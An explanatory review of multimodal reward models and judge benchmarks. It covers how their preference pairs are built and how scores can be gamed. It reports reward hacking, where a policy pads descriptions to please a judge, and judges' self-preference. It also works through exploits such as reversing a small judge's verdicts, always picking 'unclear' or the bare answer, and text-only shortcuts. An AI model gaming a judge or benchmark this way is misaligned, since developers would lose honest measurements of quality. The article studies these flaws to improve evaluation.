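# Benchmarks for multimodal reward models: resisting gaming and self-promotion

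## What multimodal reward models do and how they are tested

A multimodal reward model is a machine-learning model that scores answers about images, or images made from a text description. Developers use its scores to train another model or to choose among that model's outputs. They need reward models because no simple formula measures the quality of a long answer about a photograph, and paying people to grade every answer in a training run costs too much. Most multimodal reward models start as a multimodal large language model (MLLM), a language model that takes images as input as well as text.

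Researchers test reward models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases with known labels. A typical case consists of an image, a question and two answers, and the model has to pick the better answer. The literature also uses the term "judge" for an MLLM prompted or trained to grade or compare answers. A judge can serve as a reward model.

### One photograph, from question to training

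In *LLaVA-Critic*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained an open MLLM to grade other models' answers. One of their examples pairs a photograph of a small train in a park with the question "What are the specifics visible in the image?" One answer describes a train with six cars on a small track, with potted plants nearby. The other describes a train with four red cars, and the same plants and park. A prompt with two such answers is a preference pair, in which the better answer (here the one with four cars) is labelled "chosen" and the worse one "rejected".

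The judge receives the photograph, the question and both answers, and is asked to decide which answer is better and explain why. In the example, it picks the answer with four cars, mainly because the other answer gets the number wrong. Its critique adds that the chosen answer is clearer and less repetitive. Checking the number of cars requires looking at the photograph, but clarity and repetition can be judged from the text alone.

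The same example also shows single-answer scoring, in which the judge grades one answer on its own. The judge gives a score of 85 to the answer with four cars and remarks that the train is standing still, although the answer says it is travelling. The rejected answer makes the same mistake, so the mistake could not have decided the pairwise comparison, and the pairwise critique never mentions it. A pairwise verdict only says which answer is better, so the winner may still be wrong about the image.

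To turn verdicts into training, Xiong and colleagues let the policy, which is the model in training, write $K$ different answers to a question about an image. The judge compares every pair of answers in both orders, which makes $K(K-1)$ comparisons. Each comparison yields a relative score $a_{ij}$, the score of answer $j$ measured against answer $i$. The total for answer $i$ is what it earned against the others minus what the others earned against it:

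$$r_i = \sum_{k \neq i} a_{ki} - \sum_{l \neq i} a_{il}$$

The answers with the highest and lowest totals become a new preference pair. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then makes the policy more likely to write the higher-scoring answer and less likely to write the lower-scoring one, and the cycle repeats with the updated policy. With five answers, it takes twenty comparisons to produce one pair. No person reviews any of this, so if the judge had miscounted the cars, the policy would have trained on the wrong number.

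### A number or a written verdict

Judges come in two main designs, and the older one outputs only a number. An MLLM normally ends in a layer that converts its internal state into probabilities for the next word. *The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) replaces that layer with a scalar head, a linear layer that converts the same state into one score $r(v,q,a)$ for an image $v$, a question $q$ and an answer $a$.

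The training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It makes the probability that the chosen answer $a^+$ beats the rejected answer $a^-$ depend only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(a^+ \succ a^- \mid v,q) = \sigma\big(r(v,q,a^+) - r(v,q,a^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training then minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, the negative logarithm of this probability averaged over a set $\mathcal{S}$ of preference pairs:

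$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(v,q,a^+,a^-) \in \mathcal{S}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(v,q,a^+) - r(v,q,a^-)\big)\Big]$$

If the two train answers get equal scores, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the answer with four cars leads by 2 points, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13; if it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13. Each pair's effect on training is proportional to the probability the model gives to the wrong order, so a pair it already ranks correctly by a wide margin has little effect. The formula doesn't include the reason one answer is better, so the model can lower the loss by using any feature that separates chosen from rejected answers in the training data, whether that is the number of cars or the length of the answer.

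The same formula applies to generated images, except that the prompt is text and the two candidates are images. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) makes the underlying assumption explicit: a preference depends only on the quality of each candidate separately, not on how the two interact. This assumption allows a scalar model to score one candidate in isolation.

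The scores have no fixed zero, however. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that adding a constant to the scores of all answers to the same prompt leaves the loss unchanged. An answer about the train photograph and an answer about a medical scan may therefore not be equally good even if both score 0.8. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt are unaffected.

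The other design, the generative reward model, keeps the layer that predicts words and writes out its judgment. *MSRL* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that takes an instruction, the image, the question and both answers as input, reasons in text, and finishes with a letter, A or B. The simplest training loss is the negative log-probability of the correct letter. More recent work uses reinforcement learning, with one point for following the output format and one for ending on the correct letter. Neither point depends on how the reasoning describes the image, so a critique that misdescribes it can still earn both points. Xiong and colleagues instead trained their judge to reproduce reasons written by GPT-4o as well as its judgments.

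*Omni-Reward* (2025) includes a model of each design. A scalar head gives finely graded scores but no reasons. A written verdict gives a person something to inspect, but its grades are usually coarse and must be converted to numbers for training. For one reward in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the judge labels each answer grounded, partially grounded or not grounded in the image. These labels become +2.0, +0.5 and −2.0, and half of that value counts toward the total reward. Hybrid models, which Wu (2025) calls semi-scalar in *Sailing by the Stars*, produce both a score and a critique.

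### What the score is for

Reinforcement learning is the most demanding use. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts the policy towards answers that score well. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the standard objective, in which $x$ is the prompt (here image and question), $y$ an answer and $\pi_\theta$ the policy:

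$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model, usually the policy as it was before this stage of training. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this movement. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy near familiar answers, where the reward model is more likely to be right.

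Developers often combine learned scores with fixed rules. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a family of MLLMs from Alibaba, describes using rules for tasks whose answers can be checked mechanically. For open-ended tasks, other Qwen models judge each answer against a reference answer. *BaseReward* (2025) tries three ways to set the reward on questions with known answers: an exact-match rule, the reward model's score alone, and a hybrid that checks for an exact match first.

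Best-of-N selection needs no training. The policy generates $N$ answers to one question, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. Li, Fan and colleagues use $N = 16$. A scalar model then needs 16 scorings, whereas a pairwise judge that compared every pair of answers in both orders would need 240 comparisons.

Evaluators also use the score to rank models. They give several models the same questions, have a judge grade the answers, and order the models by average score or win rate. A faulty judge then distorts the published ranking but doesn't change the models themselves.

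### How benchmarks score a judge

The usual measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the judge picks the chosen answer. For a scalar model and $n$ pairs,

$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[r(v_i,q_i,a_i^+) > r(v_i,q_i,a_i^-)\big],$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. For a judge that writes its verdict, a pair counts as correct if the final letter matches the label. Guessing gives 50%. The size of the lead drops out of the measure, so a win by 0.01 counts as much as a win by 5. Some benchmarks, among them the one that Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) built in *VL-RewardBench*, also report a macro average: they compute accuracy for each type of task and average the results, so that the largest category does not dominate.

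A reward model's accuracy depends on the pairs it is tested on. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that a benchmark's answers are fixed and often come from other models, whereas during reinforcement learning the reward model scores only what the current policy writes. If the two kinds of answer differ a lot, benchmark accuracy can be misleading. For a similar reason, *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for text-only reward models, treats accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for good training.

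When a judge reads two answers together, their order can affect which one it prefers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) defines "position bias" as a tendency to favor answers in a certain position. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) uses "position flip" for a single case of this bias, in which swapping the two answers changes which one the judge prefers. Order can't affect scalar models that score each answer separately.

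Position bias can distort accuracy figures. A judge that always picks the first answer scores 100% on a benchmark that always shows the preferred answer first, but about 50% if the order is random. Zheng and colleagues recommend a stricter procedure, in which the judge sees each pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time. An answer wins only if the judge picks it both times, and any other result is a tie. If ties count as misses, a judge that always picks the first answer scores 0% and one that guesses at random scores about 25%, so this procedure needs a different baseline from the usual 50%. *VL-RewardBench* shows the judge each pair five times in random order and uses the majority verdict. This keeps a fixed preference for one position from inflating accuracy, but it does not identify the pairs on which the order decided the verdict.

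Judges can also be tested by having them score single answers. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) show a judge an image, a question and one proposed answer, without a reference answer. The judge chooses among four grades, from definitely incorrect to definitely correct. The rates at which it rejects wrong answers and right answers are measured separately, which makes it easy to identify a judge that accepts nearly everything. Pairwise accuracy does not reveal this leniency, because the judge must reject one answer in every pair. However, Zheng and colleagues note that single scores may miss small differences between answers and may shift when the judge model changes.

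### Gaming the judge and gaming the benchmark

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving what the designers wanted it to measure, or while harming it. Wang, Tian and colleagues write the true goal as $r^\star(x,y)$ and the measured reward as $\tilde{r}(x,y)$. Reward hacking occurs when training moves the policy towards answers with high $\tilde{r}$ and lower $r^\star$. They link it to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

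If a judge favors detailed answers, a policy trained against it can gain reward by adding a conductor and a station clock to the description of the train, whether or not the photograph shows them. The score then rises while the description gets worse. Researchers have measured this effect in real training runs. Best-of-N selection has the same problem in a milder form, because a larger $N$ makes it more likely that one of the answers scores well because of the judge's errors.

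In that example the policy games the judge. Benchmarks can also be gamed, which benefits the judge being tested or the developer who wants it to score well. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) uses "benchmark gaming" to mean strategic actions that improve a particular model's place on a leaderboard, such as training it on the test data. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) raises a similar concern about developers who tune their models for Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two anonymous chatbots.

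A benchmark score can also be inflated unintentionally, for instance when a judge learns a text-only shortcut, a pattern in the wording of answers that predicts the label without the image. In the train example, the rejected answer is longer, so a judge that preferred shorter answers would get this pair right without counting the cars.

Detecting a policy that games its judge requires evaluating the policy's answers by a measure other than that judge's score, while detecting an inflated benchmark result requires testing the judge on pairs that lack the suspected pattern. An inflated result can also lead to gaming, because a developer who trusts it may choose that judge as a reward model and train the next policy on its flawed scores.

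Self-promotion, in which a model or its developer influences the model's grade, takes three forms. The first is self-preference, in which a judge scores its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. Zheng and colleagues call this self-enhancement bias, and *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) examines it in multimodal judges. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) cautions that a judge may also pick its own answer because that answer is better. Second, an answer can include material that makes it look better than it is, such as the fake citation that *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) adds to the worse of two answers, or the plausible explanations that Cai and colleagues attach to wrong ones. Third, developers grade their own models. *BaseReward* ranks its own reward model first on a benchmark, and Alibaba uses Qwen models to score a new Qwen model's answers during training.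 Both developers have a stake in the results, but that does not show that any score is wrong.

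## How existing benchmarks build their answer pairs, and what the construction gives away

Most teams build a benchmark's preference pairs by taking prompts from older datasets, having models write the answers, and using other models to draft labels or find hard cases. Any of these steps can leave a pattern in the pairs that a judge can exploit.

### VL-RewardBench

VL-RewardBench takes its 1,250 answer pairs from seven older datasets, five of which already came with answer pairs and labels. Two of the five, VLFeedback and WildVision, cover general questions about images. GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model with vision, labelled VLFeedback, and visitors to an online demo labelled WildVision. The other three, POVID, RLAIF-V and RLHF-V, concern hallucination, in which an answer describes something the image does not show. POVID created its worse answers by inserting errors into correct descriptions.

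Li and colleagues used four small MLLMs (LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.6-7B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B) to find the hard cases among these pairs. Each model judged every pair three times, with the answers in random order, and its majority choice counted as its verdict. They kept only the 3,785 pairs that all four models got wrong. They reasoned that a mistake shared by four models probably reflects a general weakness of MLLMs rather than a quirk of one model.

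Selecting pairs that judges got wrong also selects mislabelled pairs, because a judge that correctly evaluates a mislabelled pair is marked wrong. Three authors therefore checked the pairs by hand, and two more reviewed what was left. They removed pairs with a wrong label, pairs in which both answers were wrong, pairs that differed only in style, poor images, and questions that needed specialist knowledge. This left 932 pairs, about a quarter of those the filter had selected. Of these, 183 are general questions and 749 concern hallucination. On a sample of 100 pairs, the annotators' agreement (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level) averaged 0.70, so some doubtful labels may remain.

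The other 318 pairs test reasoning, and the small judges played no part in choosing them. Their questions come from MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level exam questions, and MathVerse, a set of maths problems with diagrams. Both have answer keys but no answer pairs, so GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the answers. Li and colleagues paired two answers only if

$$\frac{|l_1 - l_2|}{\min(l_1, l_2)} < 0.1,$$

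where $l_1$ and $l_2$ are their word counts. An answer of 100 words could therefore meet one of 109 words but not one of 110. GPT-4o drafted the labels, and the authors checked them against the answer key. If both answers were correct, the one with more complete and logical reasoning won.

Li and colleagues checked the difference in length between chosen and rejected answers across the whole benchmark and found it centered on zero, so a judge that always picks the longer answer should gain little. This check can miss a bias toward long answers in one source and short answers in another, since the two would cancel out.

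### Reversing a small judge

Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the four models in the filter, scores 28.3% on the finished benchmark. Guessing on 1,250 pairs gives 50%, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so a score of 28.3% can't be bad luck. The model's verdicts carry a lot of information about the labels, but they point the wrong way. A program could run Qwen2-VL-7B on each pair and submit the opposite verdict:

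$$100\% - 28.3\% = 71.7\%$$

That beats every model in the launch results, where Gemini 1.5 Pro led with 67.2%. Li and colleagues report GPT-4o's score as 65.4% in their abstract and 65.8% in their results table.

| Judge | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Overall | Macro average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 31.6 | 19.1 | 51.1 | 28.3 | 33.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, reversed (calculated) | 68.4 | 80.9 | 48.9 | 71.7 | 66.1 |
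| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 67.6 | 70.5 | 65.8 | 62.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.8 | 72.5 | 64.2 | 67.2 | 62.5 |

The reversed row is calculated from the published scores, not measured in an experiment. It assumes that every miss was a readable vote for the wrong answer. A reply with no readable verdict can't be reversed, so its pair stays a miss. If $u$% of replies are unreadable, the reversed score falls to $(71.7 - u)$%. More than 5.9% of replies would have to be unreadable for the score to drop below GPT-4o's 65.8%.

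The gain comes entirely from the categories that went through the filter. Qwen2-VL-7B performs close to chance on the reasoning pairs, and reversal barely changes its score there. The lead is smaller in the macro average.

The trick would also work with Phi-3.5-Vision, a small model that Li and colleagues did not use for filtering. It scores 28.2%, so reversing its choices would give 71.8%. This supports their hypothesis that small models share mistakes. It also means that a developer could exploit the filter without knowing which models were in it.

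A reversed judge would be a terrible reward model. Li and colleagues also tested judges on randomly sampled pairs with the same mix of tasks, where the judges did consistently better and the Gemini models scored above 95%. Reversing a judge that usually gets ordinary pairs right makes it usually wrong, and a policy trained on its verdicts would learn to write worse answers. The benchmark's strong correlation with best-of-N results comes from ordinary judges, so it isn't evidence about a reversed one. Reporting scores on both random and hard pairs would expose the reversal.

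Developers are unlikely to submit a reversed judge on purpose, but training can produce a milder version of the same behaviour. In *R1-Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a judge on pairs for which GPT-4o had needed at least two attempts to reach the labelled verdict, or had failed three times. Training on such pairs may teach a judge to examine answers more carefully, but it may also teach it to mark down whatever other models usually favour, which would raise its score on a benchmark built from other models' mistakes.

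### Multimodal RewardBench

In *Multimodal RewardBench*, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) compiled 5,211 answer pairs in six areas: general correctness, general preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and visual question answering. They did not select pairs based on whether judges got them wrong.

For the 1,277 general pairs, they picked two of six MLLMs at random to answer each prompt. Three annotators marked each answer as correct or incorrect and said which was better. If exactly one answer was correct, the pair went into the correctness category. If both were correct or both incorrect, it went into the preference category, where the label records which answer people liked more. The team dropped ties and pairs on which all three annotators disagreed. In pilot rounds, the annotators had often flagged trivial or debatable faults, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor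 was water or oil. The team then refined the instructions, mainly by telling annotators to focus on major errors and omissions, which raised unanimous agreement about correctness from 61% to 75%.

The 1,144 knowledge and maths pairs are the most carefully constructed. One model wrote ten answers to each question, and the team paired one that reached the right result with one that did not. If all ten were right or all ten wrong, they dropped the question, which removed 20% of the prompts. Subject experts, recruited through the annotation company Surge AI at $250 an hour, then read the reasoning behind each correct result and removed 40% of the remaining pairs because that reasoning was flawed. A benchmark that only checked final results against an answer key would have kept those pairs and labelled the answers with flawed reasoning as better.

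The other 2,790 pairs, more than half of the benchmark, take their labels from existing datasets. They cover visual question answering (1,200 pairs), safety (1,008) and coding (582), and these three categories contain the most obvious regularities. In the visual question-answering pairs, the chosen answer is the correct option or number, and the rejected one is a wrong option or number that the team generated.

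At launch, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro led with 72.0%, just ahead of GPT-4o at 71.5%. The public release omits 500 pairs built from a collection of hateful memes because of that collection's license, so overall scores on the remaining 4,711 pairs are not directly comparable with the launch figures.

### When the right answer never changes

The safety category includes 508 pairs about social bias, and the chosen answer in every pair is "unclear". A typical prompt shows a photograph of a person and asks whether the person is rich or poor. Appearance alone can't settle this, so "unclear" is correct and the rejected answer is a guess such as "poor".

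A judge could therefore follow a one-line rule: if one of the answers is "unclear", pick it. The rule scores 100% on these pairs without the photograph or even the question. Combined with coin tosses on the other 4,703 pairs, it would give an expected overall score of

$$\frac{508 + 0.5 \times 4703}{5211} \approx 54.9\%.$$

Three of the eight judges that Yasunaga and colleagues tested scored less than that. One of them, Llama-3.2-11B, picked "unclear" in only 20.9% of the bias pairs. Adding the rule would raise its overall score from 52.4% to about 60.1% without changing its other judgments.

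The items reveal a real fault in a judge that prefers "poor" to "unclear", but they cannot distinguish a judge that detects when a photograph is insufficient from one that favours cautious answers. Distinguishing them would require matching items in which the image settles the question and "unclear" is wrong.

*Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) leaves the safety pairs out of its tests on Multimodal RewardBench because "unclear" is always the chosen answer. Its own benchmark, M-JudgeBench, has a larger case of the same problem.

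M-JudgeBench has 3,712 pairs, sorted by the skill they test. In 1,364 pairs, a judge compares a correct and an incorrect chain of reasoning of similar length. Another 738 pairs test whether a judge notices a bad step in an answer that still reaches the right result. The remaining 1,610 test whether length sways the judge. Some pair a short correct answer with a long incorrect one, and others do the reverse. Based on the published percentages, there are 325 pairs of each kind, so always picking the shorter or the longer answer does no better than chance on them.

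The other length pairs have no such counterpart. For questions on which every answering model had failed, Chen and colleagues paired a bare correct result, such as "Final Answer: X", with a long but wrong chain of reasoning. The idea was to see whether judges fall for an elaborate argument, and they do: Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the right answer in 23.3% of these pairs and GPT-4o in 4.4%. But the bare answer is always correct. The percentages imply that there are 960 such pairs, about a quarter of the benchmark. A rule that picks the bare answer in these pairs and tosses a coin everywhere else would score

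$$\frac{960 + 0.5 \times 2752}{3712} \approx 62.9\%.$$

By this calculation, the coin-tossing rule would beat GPT-5 in thinking mode (56.6%) and the best judge that Chen and colleagues trained (62.4%). Of the judges they compared, only Gemini 2.5 Pro did better (64.8%). The subtask can still show that a judge is vulnerable to elaborate wrong answers, but a high score is hard to interpret unless the benchmark also includes pairs in which the bare answer is wrong.

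### Selecting hard pairs by disagreement

Earlier benchmarks prioritized things other than difficulty. MLLM-as-a-Judge (2024) was the first to test MLLMs as judges. It uses academic image-understanding tasks and includes scores for single answers as well as comparisons. MJ-Bench (2024) turned to generated images and, according to Wu, covers four qualities: whether the image matches the text, safety, image quality and social bias. MM-RLHF-RewardBench (2025) drew on a wider range of real-world prompts. *BaseReward* and R1-Reward both report scores on it, alongside VL-RewardBench and Multimodal RewardBench.

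Two benchmarks from late 2025 also use judges to find hard pairs, but avoid the weakness that makes VL-RewardBench reversible. In *Multi-Crit*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025) collected 3,538 pairs of answers, asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet which answer in each pair was better, and discarded the pairs on which all three agreed. This filter doesn't use the correct label, so it doesn't systematically select pairs that a particular judge gets wrong, and reversing that judge's verdicts offers no built-in gain.

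*Multi-Crit* also replaces the single label with several. Annotators compared the same two answers on one criterion at a time, such as factual accuracy, clarity or creativity. The finished benchmark has 425 prompts and 1,425 of these labels. In 315 of the prompts the labels conflict: one answer might be more accurate and the other more expressive. The strictest measure, pluralistic accuracy, counts a prompt as correct only if the judge gets every criterion right:

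$$\mathrm{PAcc} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{y}_{x,c} = y_{x,c} \text{ for all } c \in C_x\big]$$

Here $X$ is the set of prompts with their answer pairs, $C_x$ the criteria for pair $x$, $\hat{y}_{x,c}$ the judge's choice and $y_{x,c}$ the human label.

This measure penalizes a judge that forms one overall impression and repeats it for every criterion. Such a judge fails every prompt whose labels conflict, which is 68.9% of the open-ended prompts and 86.5% of the reasoning prompts, so it could score at most 31.1% and 13.5%. Guessing would score roughly 10%, since each prompt has a little over three criteria on average. The best judge at launch, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 32.8% on open-ended prompts and 53.2% on reasoning prompts. Its open-ended score was barely above the ceiling for a judge that ignores the criteria, although o4-mini did distinguish between criteria in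 many of the conflicting cases.

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (MMRB2; Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to models that produce images as well as text. It has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks: making an image from text, editing images, writing answers that mix text and images, and reasoning about images. For the first three tasks, nine judges compared each pair in both orders, which gave 18 verdicts. The researchers dropped a pair as too easy if at least 90% of the verdicts agreed. Three annotators then rated each remaining pair without knowing which model had produced which answer.

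If nearly all the judges prefer the same wrong image, this filter drops the pair before any annotator sees it. Hu and colleagues argue that the filter removes only near-trivial pairs because it uses nine varied judges and a threshold of 90%. That is plausible for most of the discarded pairs, but the mistakes that judges share are the ones a policy could exploit most reliably, whichever judge its developers choose. MMRB2 may contain too few pairs that expose these shared mistakes, whereas VL-RewardBench consists largely of them. Annotating a random sample of the discarded pairs would give an estimate of how many such pairs the filter removed.

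Hu and colleagues also filtered the human labels in MMRB2. They removed pairs with widely differing ratings, ratings near the midpoint or a tied vote, and kept about half. Annotators agreed 95.6% of the time on the remaining pairs. Because these pairs were chosen for their clear human preference, the figure shouldn't be used to estimate how often people agree about generated images in general.

When MMRB2 launched, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average over the four tasks, at 76.3%, followed by GPT-5 at 72.2%. GPT-4o, long popular for grading other models, scored 59.7%. Some pairs in the reasoning task compare an answer that includes images, such as a sketch or an enlarged detail, with a text-only answer. GPT-5 was right in 88.2% of these pairs when the better answer included images, but in only 38.9% when it was text-only. MMRB2 contains similar numbers of both kinds, so a judge that always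 picks the answer with images scores about 50% on these pairs. The bare-answer pairs in M-JudgeBench lack this balance.

### When the writer predicts the label

If the better answers come from one kind of writer and the worse answers from another, a judge can also learn to predict the label by recognising the writer.

The clearest example of a construction that could give away the answer is a set of 300 coding pairs in Multimodal RewardBench. Each prompt contains a picture of an equation, table or algorithm and a request for the LaTeX code that produces it. The chosen answer is always the reference code from the source dataset, and the rejected answer is always a model's attempt that produced a visibly different picture, with a similarity score below 0.7. Model-written code often has recognisable habits of spacing, naming and formatting. A judge that could recognise them would get all 300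 pairs right without checking either answer against the picture.

The judges tested at launch don't seem to have benefited much from the fact that humans wrote the references and models wrote the mistakes. The best judge scored 65.1% on coding overall, and several were close to 50%. But these were general-purpose models that had only been given a prompt. A reward model trained on such pairs could easily learn to tell human-written code from model-written code. A simple fix is to have models write both programs, and choose one that reproduces the picture and one that does not.

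For the knowledge and maths pairs, Yasunaga and colleagues had one model write both answers so that the comparison would depend on correctness and not on style. Later results from MMRB2 suggest that this matters, since judges do worse on the 57.4% of its pairs that come from a single model. When comparing generated images, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people on 79.7% of the pairs from two different models and 70.4% of those from the same model. Across the three tasks that involve generating images, the best judges' agreement with people was about 5 to 13 points lower on same-model pairs.

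Hu and colleagues attribute this to quality, because two models differ more in ability than two attempts by one model. Style could also explain it, and M-JudgeBench offers some evidence for this. Every comparison of reasoning chains in that benchmark pairs a correct result with an incorrect one, whether or not the same model wrote both. Even so, with short chains, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 80.8% on pairs from different models and 57.7% on pairs from the same model. With long chains the gap was only about 3 points. The judge may have recognised a generally stronger model by its style and trusted it, or errors may stand out more when the two answers take different approaches. A useful check would be to calculate the score from always choosing the model with the better overall record on pairs from different models.

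Length matching removes one of the easiest clues to authorship, since some models write much more than others. *Multi-Crit* mostly keeps pairs whose length ratio is between 0.7 and 1.4, a looser limit than the 10% that Li and colleagues used for their reasoning pairs. For its same-model pairs, *Multi-Crit* samples five answers and takes the two that differ most in content, which avoids near-copies.

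### Training data from the same sources

Scores on VL-RewardBench rose quickly after its launch. In early 2025, *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* reported 65.8% overall, the best among open models, and a macro average of 70.0%, the best of any model in its comparison. R1-Reward then improved on the previous best results by 8.4% on VL-RewardBench and 14.3% on Multimodal RewardBench. When Chen and colleagues compared judges in 2026, R1-Reward scored 71.9% on VL-RewardBench, almost exactly what Qwen2-VL-7B would score if each of its choices were reversed. The top score in that comparison was 81.6%.

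Part of this rise may come from training data that resembles the test. The 749 hallucination pairs in VL-RewardBench, 60% of the total, come from POVID, RLAIF-V and RLHF-V. All three began as training data for making MLLMs more faithful to images, and reward-model developers use such datasets too. Chen and colleagues, for example, trained on POVID and RLAIF-V. A developer who uses these datasets without checking for duplicates may train on the test pairs themselves.

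Chen and colleagues did check, and removed the questions that also appear in VL-RewardBench. They then trained six models on about 142,000 pairs from public datasets. The results for four of them, before and after training, show how differently the benchmarks responded:

| Model | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench, without safety | M-JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | 39.9 → 72.6 | 57.0 → 62.3 | 45.7 → 44.1 |
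| Qwen3-VL-2B | 55.3 → 70.1 | 56.2 → 59.9 | 46.0 → 48.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 63.9 → 77.2 | 65.7 → 65.4 | 50.8 → 53.5 |
| UnifiedReward (7B) | 75.9 → 81.6 | 62.3 → 63.5 | 48.0 → 51.2 |

LLaVA gained almost 33 points on VL-RewardBench, about 5 on Multimodal RewardBench and none on M-JudgeBench. Memorised test questions can't easily explain this, since Chen and colleagues had removed them from the training data. But removing duplicates does not change how the remaining answer pairs were made. In POVID, the worse answer is a correct description with errors inserted. A model trained on thousands of these can learn what an inserted error looks like, and the test contains more of them.

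A more favorable possible explanation is that the models became better at detecting hallucination, since the training data includes many examples of it. All six models also improved at finding bad steps in M-JudgeBench's reasoning chains, so at least some of what they learned carried over to pairs made in another way. This improvement is hard to see in M-JudgeBench's overall score because the 960 bare-answer pairs lower that score. Still, the gain is several times larger on the benchmark that shares its sources with the training data, so it is weak evidence that the models are better judges in general. Testing them on new hallucination pairs, made by a method that none of the training sets used, would help separate the two explanations.

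The project behind MM-RLHF-RewardBench also trained a reward model, so the training and test pairs could share prompts, answering models and annotators even if no pair appears in both. A high score for that model may then partly reflect similarity between the training and test data.

The benchmarks also overlap. VL-RewardBench, Multimodal RewardBench and M-JudgeBench all take questions from MMMU-Pro, and VL-RewardBench, *Multi-Crit* and M-JudgeBench all take questions from MathVerse. A judge trained on those questions may therefore do well on several benchmarks, and its scores would look like independent confirmation when they are not. For the prompts they borrowed, Hu and colleagues used only the test portions of existing datasets, which developers are supposed to keep out of training. This lowers the risk if developers follow that rule.

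Comparisons of published scores also need some caution. Chen and colleagues report that R1-Reward scores 80.1% on Multimodal RewardBench without its safety pairs, while every other model in their results scores between 56% and 67%. R1-Reward does not stand out on VL-RewardBench. The gap may be real, but a difference in prompts or in the set of pairs could also produce it, and only rerunning all the judges under identical conditions would resolve the question.

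## How a judge can score well without looking at the image

A judge that has learned what wrong answers usually sound like can do well on a benchmark without using the image. Researchers measure this with a blind test, in which they remove the image and see how much the judge's accuracy drops. In such tests on trained reward models and on general-purpose MLLMs prompted to act as judges, accuracy has barely fallen.

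### Reward models trained on preference pairs

In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of three datasets: VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V. Each model started from InternVL2-8B, an open MLLM, and had a scalar head. VLFeedback has about 79,000 training prompts, POVID has about 16,000, and RLHF-V has about 5,000. The better answers in RLHF-V are model answers that people corrected.

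The team tested each reward model on held-out pairs from all three datasets, which gave nine combinations of training and test data:

| Trained on | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| POVID | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
| RLHF-V | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

Reward models averaged 91.4% accuracy when the training and test pairs came from the same dataset and 68.1% when they came from different ones. The model trained on POVID got every POVID pair right but did no better than guessing on RLHF-V. The amount of training data explains little of this gap. A model trained on only 3,000 VLFeedback prompts averaged 78.8% on the other two datasets, compared with 79.3% when trained on all 79,000.

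Li and colleagues then tested reward models without images. Those trained with images lost an average of 2.8 points on familiar data. Those trained without images scored 85.4% on VLFeedback, 99.5% on POVID and 85.5% on RLHF-V, on average only 1.2 points below models trained and tested with images. The wording of the answers therefore predicts nearly as many labels as the wording and image together. The text-only models also did poorly on unfamiliar datasets, so most of what they had learned was specific to one dataset.

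POVID shows how such a pattern can arise. The errors inserted into its worse answers often describe things the question did not ask about. Suppose the question is how many cars a train has, and the answers are "Four" and "Six, and the conductor is waving from a window." A reward model can reject the second answer because it mentions the conductor, without counting the cars. When the team slightly edited both answers in one POVID pair, neither the standard nor the text-only reward model scored the better answer higher.

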